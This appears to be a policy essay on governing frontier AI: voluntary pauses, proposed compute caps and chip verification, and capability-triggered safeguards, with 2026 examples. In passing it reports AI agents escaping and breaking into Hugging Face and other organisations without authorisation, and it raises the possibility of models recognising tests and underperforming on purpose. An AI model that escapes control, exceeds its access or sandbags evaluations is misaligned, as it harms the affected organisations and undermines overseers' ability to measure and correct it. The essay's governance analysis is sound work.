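After an agent escapes, its developer can cut off its access, trace what it did and warn anyone it may have harmed. These steps belong to preparedness because they limit the effects of an event that has already happened. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its agents. The better shutdown systems it built during the September pause will also help contain future escapes.

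Halting other training runs after an agent escapes is a precaution, because it is meant to prevent another escape and does nothing about the first. Containment is finished when the agent is offline and the damage is under control, but a precautionary halt can reasonably continue after that. OpenAI said it had contained the September incident, and it used the rest of the pause to strengthen its defences. Anthropic's winter delay was purely precautionary, since there was no incident to contain.

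OpenAI's escape exercise is harder to classify. The company had a named threat in mind, which suggests precaution, but it started a new process that brought the danger into the open, as virologists do when they engineer a new influenza virus. That suggests pre-emption. One of the flaws the exercise revealed was outside the company, in Brotli, a data compression tool used in popular web software. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying fault in February without realizing it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. They have since released one.

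### Slow down or stop?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. (In February it had dropped an earlier pledge to pause.)

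Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this answer conflates two questions. He asks whether Amodei would welcome an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If so, the obstacle is getting other countries to agree, which diplomacy might achieve. If not, the disagreement is about whether developers can make AI safe while building it. Mowshowitz also sees no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that it could not build AI safely and therefore had to stop.

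The mathematician Olle Häggström objects more bluntly, comparing AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. Amodei's September essay seemed to him to propose slowing to 50 km/h, when the driver needs to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised the figure to 85 km/h after reading the essay's sequel.

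Häggström was provoked by Anthropic's plan to experiment with a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI models develop their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Häggström supposes that reaching a critical level would take six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, so the waits would add up to 84 days. Amodei wants legislation to start with a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which over six generations comes to between 12 and 18 months, roughly the extra year or two he hopes for. The real delay would be shorter if researchers could do other useful work while they waited.

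The law Amodei proposes might provide the time he says is necessary, while Anthropic's voluntary version would provide less than a quarter of it. Whether even 18 months would be enough depends on how far ahead developers can see danger. Slowing down helps if they can see it in time to stop, and Amodei thinks that studying current models will let them see further ahead. If Häggström is right that nobody can see where the danger begins, slowing down would only delay the disaster.

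Competition limits how long one company or country can wait. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones. A six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of the American lead, and a delay of a year or two would use up all of it unless China also slowed down or fell further behind. That may be why Amodei combines pacing with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and stronger protection against model theft, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains.

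### Does international law require a halt?

Druzin and colleagues argue that states have a legal duty to regulate AI development because of the risk of extinction. In their view, the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law that now extends beyond the environment to existential risks that are scientifically uncertain. They argue that the right to life makes precaution a duty, because human rights law requires states to protect people's lives as well as to refrain from taking them. They find that current laws do not meet this duty. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires that people be able to deactivate certain systems safely, but does not directly address extinction.

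The precautionary principle would not create this duty by itself. The Rio version only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. A government can rely on it to restrict AI, but can still give other reasons for waiting, such as cost. The duty has to come from the right to life. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life.

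"Reasonably foreseeable" is a higher standard than the one Druzin and colleagues start from, which is that the risk is not zero. Almost any imaginable disaster has a probability above zero, so a duty triggered by that alone would be even less selective than Cheney's rule about a 1 per cent chance. Druzin and colleagues also offer better evidence, a 2022 survey in which more than a third of language-processing researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They add that these respondents put the odds of extinction at 10 per cent or more, but that figure seems to come from a separate survey, which their footnote also cites.

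Courts have also been slower to accept the principle as binding. In 2011 judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, but did not say that it had become so. Even if the duty exists, it is a duty to regulate, which a government could plausibly meet with compulsory testing or audits, without halting development. The argument therefore supports regulating AI in some way more strongly than it supports a pause in particular.

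### When waiting costs lives

Sunstein's objection that strong precaution forbids both acting and not acting applies to a pause in AI development. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, some people will die during a pause who would otherwise have lived, much as his father died a few years before doctors learned to cure his disease. Deaths during a pause are as irreversible as anything the pause could prevent, so a rule against all irreversible harm would prohibit both the pause and the training.

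The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that the precautionary principle needs a consistency test: the version used to justify a measure must not also rule that measure out. If a merely conceivable catastrophe is enough reason to halt AI, then merely conceivable harms from the halt are enough reason not to. People who instead require a realistic mechanism and some evidence can apply that standard both to the harms of AI and to the harms of halting it, and may find that only one side meets it.

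Proportionality gives another reply, because it asks which harm is larger. For a pause, a rough calculation is possible. Suppose that

- *d* is the number of lives a year that AI would save,
- *t* is the length of the delay in years,
- *N* is the number of people alive, and
- *r* is the amount by which the delay lowers the probability of extinction.

The delay saves more lives than it costs, on average, if

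*r* × *N* > *d* × *t*.

Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, and about 8.2 billion people are alive. If AI would cure all cancer, a pause that delayed the cure by a year would result in about 10 million more deaths. The pause would be worth those deaths if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than about 0.12 percentage points. For a six-week delay, the threshold would be about 0.014 percentage points.

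These thresholds are low but above zero, and *r* can be negative. If a careful developer pauses and a careless one overtakes it, the delay leads to deaths and also makes extinction more likely. Amodei's argument about authoritarian states is a claim that *r* would be negative if only democracies paused. He also rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed risk, because the risk depends on what developers do. On that view, a pause in which nobody does safety work has an *r* close to zero, however long it lasts.

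The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates a much greater loss from never building superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence could permanently give them the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, they would live about 1,400 years. Building it would then increase their life expectancy unless the risk of extinction was above 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 is about 40.

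This figure comes from comparing building superintelligence with never building it, which is a different choice from a short pause. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7 per cent of the world's population, so even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a one-year delay benefits people now alive if it lowers the risk of extinction by roughly 0.7 percentage points. Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best course is to move quickly until the capability exists and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly executed pause could do more harm than good.

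Two decades earlier, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he had counted everyone who might ever live. On that basis, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. The answers differ this much because he counted different people each time. Anderson's question about whose life a measure protects is meant to identify such differences. A pause mostly harms patients who are ill now and mostly benefits people who are young or not yet born.

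Irreversibility also favours pausing, although less decisively than defenders of a pause sometimes suggest. Developers can resume training after a pause, but nobody can undo an extinction, and a pause gives people time to learn which risk is greater. Sunstein accepts a version of this argument in his defence of a narrower principle for harms that are both catastrophic and irreversible, under which it can be worth giving something up to keep options open. The argument supports a pause much more strongly if people will learn something during it than if it merely postpones the decision.

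### Who has to prove what

Once people accept halting a process without proof of danger, they can easily go on to require proof of safety, as the strictest reading of the precautionary principle does. Anews reports that under OpenAI's proposal, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. Amodei wants companies to assess risks before they train or internally deploy a new frontier model, and he wants regulators to be able to block training as well as release.

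International courts have not generally used precaution to reverse the burden of proof. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach might help interpret a treaty but did not reverse the burden. A legislature can still reverse it by statute, as governments do when they require trials before a company may sell a new medicine.

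The difficulty is deciding what counts as proof. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to define the levels that developers may not pass without better safeguards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and will publish its own progress on it, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But predicting text well is not dangerous in itself, and perplexity does not show whether a model will obey. OpenAI would therefore base permission to pass the first level mainly on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

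A developer can show that a model rarely escapes, but can never prove that it will not. If agents complete *n* independent test runs without an escape, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Anthropic found break-ins in about one test run in 23,500. To show with the same confidence that a new model has a lower rate, it would need about 70,500 runs without a break-in, and the model would have to behave in tests as it does elsewhere. A regulator who demanded much stronger proof would in effect ban the model.

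Companies can game a weak standard. Mowshowitz supports independent audits but asks who would carry them out and who would decide whether a risk report was good enough. He doubts that anyone can specify a report that a determined company could not game. He also says that the labs have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

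### When a halt ends

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, and called for an international meeting on the hazards. At that meeting, held about seven months later at Asilomar in California, scientists replaced the moratorium with safety rules. When the International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, its members promised to reassess the evidence by 1990, but the moratorium is still in force. Some whale populations have recovered since, but many governments now oppose whaling on principle, even when a species is no longer in danger.

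A ban on superintelligence could develop in the same way. The Statement on Superintelligence names no body that would decide when scientists had reached a consensus, and people who thought the technology was safe might still withhold their support because they feared for their jobs. Some signatories may see that as an advantage. But a government that introduced the ban as a precaution against extinction would then need a different justification for keeping it.

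Vague conditions can also let a halt end too soon. OpenAI set its own conditions for restarting in September and judged for itself that it had met them. It says every day it waited had a "real competitive cost", and cites this as a reason for common standards, which would let a company be cautious without losing ground to rivals. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, calls the limits OpenAI now proposes "a high-level idea" and says they can rise as confidence in safety measures grows, but he doesn't say whose confidence would count. Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, says it will extend its delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January.

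## Caps on computing power

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause training in 2026 and when to resume. A cap on computing power, or compute, would take that decision away from developers. It would set in advance how much compute anyone may use to train a model or gather in one place, and it would apply even if the developer is sure that the model is safe.

### Caps and thresholds

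Several laws already contain numbers of this kind, but as thresholds rather than caps. Developers who exceed them can continue training but take on extra duties, whereas exceeding a cap would be illegal.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and mainly requires developers to publish safety information and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three laws bans training a model above its threshold.

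Because of this difference, mistakenly including a harmless model is more serious under a cap, which prevents anyone from having the model, than under a threshold, which only gives the developer some unnecessary paperwork.

### An off switch

The most detailed plans for a cap come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers think superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Earlier proposals include *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft moratorium that draws on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

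In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) distinguish between a Halt and an Off Switch. A Halt is a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier models, possibly for decades. An Off Switch is everything governments would need to impose a Halt, including legal powers, institutions and ways to monitor chips. Barnett and Scher want a Halt but recognize that few others do yet, so they mainly ask governments to preserve the option.

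An off switch is closer to precaution than to preparedness because its purpose is to prevent a disaster, although the halt is postponed. It resembles preparedness in that governments would build a capacity now and might never use it. It is hard to know when to use it. Barnett and Scher note that false alarms could be costly and that acting too late would be fatal, and they leave open who should decide.

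Others who want a halt think it is already too late for this approach. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against merely keeping the option of a halt open, because its drafters doubt that the situation will get much clearer in time. Bush argued similarly in 2002 against waiting for threats to materialize.

### The draft agreement

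In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published the text of a possible treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead it, and each could veto decisions by the technical body that runs it. The draft sets these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
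| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing, after the technical body has received the code and data |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Illegal, with the same exceptions |
| Clusters more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Legal only in declared facilities that inspectors monitor |

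The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the EU's threshold, so a model could be too small to trigger the EU's extra duties and still be illegal under the draft. Some models of the time exceeded the cap, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent, because it set limits that forced navies to scrap existing ships.

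Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the cap by mid-2025, and anyone can download some of them. Governments can't recall these models, so the draft lets people keep using them but limits further training.

The limit on clusters helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed in a low-precision number format perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small, undeclared cluster could therefore train a model that requires approval, but would find it impractical to train one that the cap forbids.

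MIRI was promoting the agreement in May 2026 with an informal *Summary* (2026). When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published it in conference proceedings that July, they still conceded in the abstract that the political will did not exist.

### Checking the chips

Barnett and Scher give four reasons why governments can control compute more easily than other ingredients of AI. Advanced training needs many chips, large collections of chips are hard to hide, officials can count them, and few companies make them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that TSMC needs.

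Verification under the draft has three parts. First, governments find existing chips and bring all clusters above the limit into declared facilities within 120 days. To find them, they can use sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers. Second, inspectors follow each new chip from the factory to its declared location. Third, they check what the chips are doing.

The third part is the hardest technically, because the draft allows people to keep running existing models, which uses the same chips as training new ones. But with the methods of 2025, training requires much faster connections between chips than running does, so inspectors could insist on slow cables, which would let a data centre answer users' questions but not train a large model. They could also install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and heat, and repeat some of the declared work to check that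 the results match. If they still can't tell what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off.

Chips that report on themselves would make all this less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop. They say that intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and can probably find one with 10,000. It is unclear whether agencies could find one with 1,000, and it may be quite difficult to find one with fewer than 100, which could still be well over the limit of 16.

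### Where Anderson's criteria disagree

Like a government-imposed pause, a cap halts a process from outside, which suggests precaution, but its timing is closer to pre-emption. When a regulator restricts a chemical, the chemical exists and somebody suspects it. A cap applies before anyone has trained or tested the model it is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues compare their draft with the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which contains an existing threat, and say that theirs would prevent a threat "from existing at all". They set the threshold low, at 10²⁴ FLOP, because nobody knows where the danger begins, and they don't claim to know that a model trained with slightly more would be dangerous.

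To make up for this ignorance, the draft also presumes that any unauthorized training above the limits is meant to create superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. A company that secretly trained a large weather model would be guilty of seeking superintelligence, whatever it had intended.

Whether the threat is determinate depends on how narrowly someone describes it, as with avian influenza. Superintelligence that escapes human control is a named danger with a proposed mechanism, but no particular model is yet known to pose it. Anderson seems to give more weight to what people do than to when they do it, so he would probably have classed a simple cap as precaution, though such a cap soon stops working.

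### How a fixed cap erodes

Developers keep finding better training methods and better data, so they need less compute each year to reach the same level of ability. If the compute required falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what once took

10²⁴ × *g*ᵗ FLOP.

Estimates of *g* vary widely. A 2024 Epoch AI study of models from 2012 to 2023 put it at about 3, and Scher and colleagues used that figure in their draft. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects other estimates of around 3 or 4. In December 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of ability and compared it with training compute. Its central estimate was 6, within a range from 1 to 50. Later that month, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*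 (2025) measured how quickly the minimum training compute needed to reach a given score fell. The median across scores was 16, and a weighted average was about 60.

The table shows how three years at each of the lower three rates would affect a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column shows how far governments would have to lower the cap to keep models at the same level of ability.

| Yearly improvement | What 10²⁴ FLOP achieves after three years, in compute at the original efficiency | Cap that would keep ability constant |
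|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 16 times | 4.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a model trained legally would match one trained with more compute than the EU's current threshold after little more than two years. At the middle rate, the cap would have to be below 10²² FLOP after three years, and the draft now lets anyone train below that level without reporting it.

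The limit on clusters would have to shrink too. With a threefold improvement each year, a limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and 0.6 after three. Inspectors who struggle to find 100 chips would then have to look for single chips.

There are good reasons to doubt the highest rates. Under the full version of the *Catch-Up* post, a commenter objected that the method could not be reliable when its results for individual scores varied so widely. In the main analysis they ranged from about 2 times a year to about 30,000. The author recalculated without two models that the commenter thought were distorting the average. The average fell from 57 to 44, but the median stayed at 16. The commenter and the author disagreed less than it seemed, since the commenter's forecast for the following year implied an improvement of about 13 times.

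A cap might also slow the improvement. The figure of 16 describes catching up with a level that others have already reached, and developers often do this by training a small model on the output of a larger one. If nobody may train larger models, developers will have no new ones to learn from. But they could still learn from the models that already exceed the cap, and some improvements arrive suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute required by a factor of 7.2.

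### From chips to research

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes an international agency that could lower the limit on compute as algorithms improve. The draft agreement also allows its technical body to lower the limit. But a lower limit only works if inspectors can find smaller clusters, and if it kept falling they would eventually have to inspect ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues are certain that inspecting ordinary computers is undesirable, and they doubt it is possible.

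Their alternative is to stop the improvement. The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. It bars governments from funding, teaching or publishing this research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal if it does not advance general abilities. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations.

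According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, however, most of the improvement might come from better data rather than better algorithms. The draft's definition of AI methods includes selecting and generating data, but a ban that covered all such work would affect many more people than a ban on new training algorithms.

Here a cap moves furthest towards pre-emption, because it targets the knowledge that would let someone do without a large training run, rather than the run itself. Cooper found a similar shift in policy on infectious disease. A research ban still restrains people, as precaution does, but the draft's precedents include measures that create something new, such as a centre set up in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their knowledge. Paying AI researchers to work on something else would change the conditions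 from which the threat might form, before anyone did anything dangerous.

A cap can also encourage the research it is meant to contain, because a company that cannot buy more chips can improve its model only by using computing power more efficiently. Scher and colleagues warn that an agreement covering only machine learning might similarly push researchers towards other kinds of AI, so they allow for restrictions on those too, including designs inspired by the brain.

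### Is compute a good proxy for danger?

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. The threshold also depends on the kind of model. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report most models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

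Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas a developer can estimate the FLOP in advance. This is a reasonable defence of using compute to decide which models deserve attention, but a weaker one of a ban, because a ban leaves no later stage at which a better test could correct the compute threshold's errors.

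Training compute is also a poor guide to what models do after training. Some models perform better when they use more compute on each answer, which a training cap does not limit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time, so a cap could have prevented the attack only by preventing the models from being built. In August 2025 the drafters thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence merely by running. They warned that once models could automate AI research, governments would also have to control the running of models, which would require more invasive checks.

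### Surveillance and incumbents

A treaty that tracks chips and interviews scientists gives governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the alternative is worse, because superintelligence built by a private company might put between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They suggest narrow legal powers, oversight by several countries and public reporting as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive only to readers who think somebody would otherwise build superintelligence fairly soon, because for anyone else the choice is between new surveillance and no new surveillance.

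The number of people governments would need to watch depends on how far the restrictions extend. The draft's estimates range from about 5,000 researchers at the leading AI companies, to 70,000 people who attend the top conferences, to about a million employees of the main hardware companies. The research ban is meant to remove the need to monitor home computers, so governments would be watching people partly in place of machines.

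Caps also favour whoever is ahead when they take effect. Companies that had already trained models above 10²⁴ FLOP could keep selling access to them, but a newcomer could not legally train a rival of the same size. Defenders can reply that the cap also stops the leaders from extending their lead, and that the limit on further training applies to their existing models. Under a cap alone, the gap would narrow over time as better algorithms helped newcomers catch up with less compute. The research ban is designed to prevent this, so adding it would tend to preserve the gap.

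Under the draft, the United States and China would each hold a veto, and other countries would join under rules they could not change. In return, the draft offers those countries supervised access to chips, and it denies access to countries that stay out. It also provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

### Why the controls tend to grow

Each restriction in the draft protects another. The cap on training needs a limit on clusters, which inspectors can't enforce unless they track chips, and all of these weaken unless governments also restrict research. Someone who accepts the first restriction because the danger is extinction has little reason to refuse the next, since a single gap could defeat the whole agreement. Scher and colleagues do stop short of some measures. They don't call for destroying existing chips, for example, because they think monitoring is feasible and the chips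 are useful. But if monitoring failed, the reasoning behind the other restrictions would support destroying the chips.

A cap also prevents researchers from gathering some of the evidence that could show it is too strict. If nobody trains above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody finds out whether new models of that size would be safe. The draft partly addresses this by having officials test models from the permitted range and by requiring a review every three years. Researchers could also keep studying the larger models that already exist. The draft's suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include a record of solving alignment problems over several years and expert agreement that the methods work. Amodei's complaint about the 2023 pause applies here, because success with weaker models may be poor evidence of success with stronger ones.

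The limits are easier to lower than to raise. If delay would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body can lower a limit immediately for 30 days. After that, the change needs the approval of both the United States and China. The head has no similar power to raise a limit that has proved needlessly low, and either country can block the increase indefinitely.

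## Safeguards triggered by measured capabilities

A cap on compute applies before anyone has tested a model, so it blocks harmless models along with dangerous ones. Instead, the leading AI developers mostly keep building, test their models for certain dangerous abilities, and promise to add protections when one appears. People in the field call this promise an if-then commitment, and the protection is a capability-triggered safeguard.

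### How an if-then commitment works

The developer first names an ability that would make a model dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, names the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The developer then tests its models for that ability and, if a model has it, applies protections chosen in advance. In this case Anthropic screens requests and answers with classifiers (separate programs that detect dangerous content), pays outsiders to look for ways around them, and guards the model against theft. The original idea was that the developer would hold the model back if the protections were not ready in time.

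*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests as tripwires rather than forecasts. Expert predictions of when AI will reach a given level differ by orders of magnitude, but a company with a tripwire does not need to know when. It only has to decide who will do what if a model reaches that level.

When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. In its announcement of a new version, Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as an attempt to deal with risks that did not exist yet but could emerge quickly. The company also hoped the policy would put pressure on its own staff, who would have to build the protections before launching a model.

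### Three company frameworks

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by March 2026. The table compares Anthropic's framework with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 |
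|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control |
| Trigger | A threshold for each danger | Two levels, High and Critical | Critical Capability Levels |
| What follows | Protections that Anthropic promises on its own, and stronger ones that it recommends to the whole industry | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | A reviewed argument for safety before release, and sometimes before large-scale internal use |

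OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies its rule for Critical models even to those the company does not plan to release. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the capability levels it considers dangerous, so that its staff have time to respond before a model reaches those levels.

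The frameworks cover only the abilities their writers thought to name. Anthropic's has no threshold for hacking. Williams and Freund note that the company removed its references to cyber operations in February 2026, and five months later it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations.

Governments have started to turn these voluntary documents into legal duties. California's law on frontier models requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that explains which thresholds they use and what they do when a model reaches one. New York's RAISE Act will require a similar document. In the European Union, a code of practice fills in the details of the AI Act. Developers who sign it, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did in 2025, agree to define risk levels in advance and to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

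These laws let developers decide how capable a model must be before it counts as dangerous. A developer in California who sets a very high threshold and never reaches it has obeyed the law. Mengesha and colleagues point out that published thresholds differ substantially between companies, and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. They want states to be able to harmonise, check and enforce the companies' commitments.

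### Precaution under the name of preparedness

Most of the measures in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are meant to prevent a disaster, although the title suggests plans for coping with one, which would be preparedness in Anderson's sense. The company takes precautions by naming a danger, such as a model that can break into well-defended systems, and restraining its own release or development of that model before the harm occurs. Its preparation consists mostly of working out these safeguards early so that staff can apply them quickly.

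A few parts do belong to preparedness. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, some of which limit the consequences or alert staff when another layer has failed. A monitor that cuts off an agent halfway through an attack works this way. Similarly, in its policy on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and to give policymakers recommendations on early detection and response. Early detection cannot prevent the release of a pathogen, but it can reduce the number of people who fall ill.

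OpenAI also wants defenders to use models like Astra, its most capable released model, to find and fix security flaws before attackers exploit them. This starts a new process instead of restraining an existing one, which suggests pre-emption, although the threat has already been identified.

### From High to Critical in seven months

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said in the system card, which reports the model's tests and safeguards, that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level but could not rule it out. It applied the safeguards triggered by a High rating as a precaution.

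On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It compared the situation to June 2025, when it had strengthened safeguards and expanded testing as its models approached the High level in biology. By 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company had "preliminary evidence" about Astra and was securing its research environments and monitoring more of its models' reasoning. The same day Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was rewriting the framework and that the new monitoring had a compute overhead of about 20 per cent.

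On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra was Critical. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a person directing every step. OpenAI began releasing it two days later, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model OpenAI has broadly deployed.

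According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the designation brought stricter isolation, monitoring and encryption of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and restricted access to its most powerful cyber features. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company admitted the restrictions would prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work on their own vulnerabilities. This precaution against one kind of attack may therefore leave some systems open to other kinds for longer.

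The dates also show a gap in the 2025 framework. Its rule about risks during development covers only Critical models, and OpenAI had not designated any model Critical before September. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were still being tested, so a rule about release could not have stopped them, and the development rule did not yet apply.

### "Cannot rule out" and "would have if he could have"

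OpenAI's phrase resembles the reasoning Massumi found among defenders of the Iraq war, who said that Saddam Hussein would have built the weapons if he could have. In both cases, people act on a danger that nobody has demonstrated, and the lack of proof does not defeat the case for acting.

The two claims differ if a test could rule out the suspected danger. Nobody could run such a test on Saddam, but OpenAI's claim was about an ability, which testers can ask a model to use. If Astra had repeatedly failed to exploit hard targets, even with good tools, many attempts and expert help, OpenAI could have ruled out the Critical level, at least for practical purposes.

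The case against Iraq also grew vaguer as searches failed, whereas OpenAI's claim grew more specific as evidence came in. OpenAI first said that it could not rule out an ability, then reported preliminary evidence, and after further tests said that the model had it. OpenAI was judging its own product, though, and the label "Critical" advertises a model's power as well as its danger.

This defence of "cannot rule out" fails if developers explain away every low score. When a model does badly on a test, someone can say that it would have succeeded if the testers had prompted it better, or that it recognized the test and did badly on purpose. The suspicion has some basis, since Anthropic warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Testers can reduce the doubt by training the model on similar tasks, or by reading its written reasoning for signs that it is holding back.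 If they do both and still treat failure as concealment, they are reasoning as Massumi describes. Developers could guard against this by publishing in advance which results would make them drop a suspicion.

### When tests reach their ceiling

A test can also stop being useful because models do too well on it. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of how well models turn software flaws into working attacks, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*. ExploitBench therefore cannot measure how much more dangerous Astra's successor is. OpenAI also used private tests and expert assessments, so the designation did not depend on that one score.

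Anthropic has had this problem in biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but these results are not enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, and developers have more powerful models by the time such a study ends.

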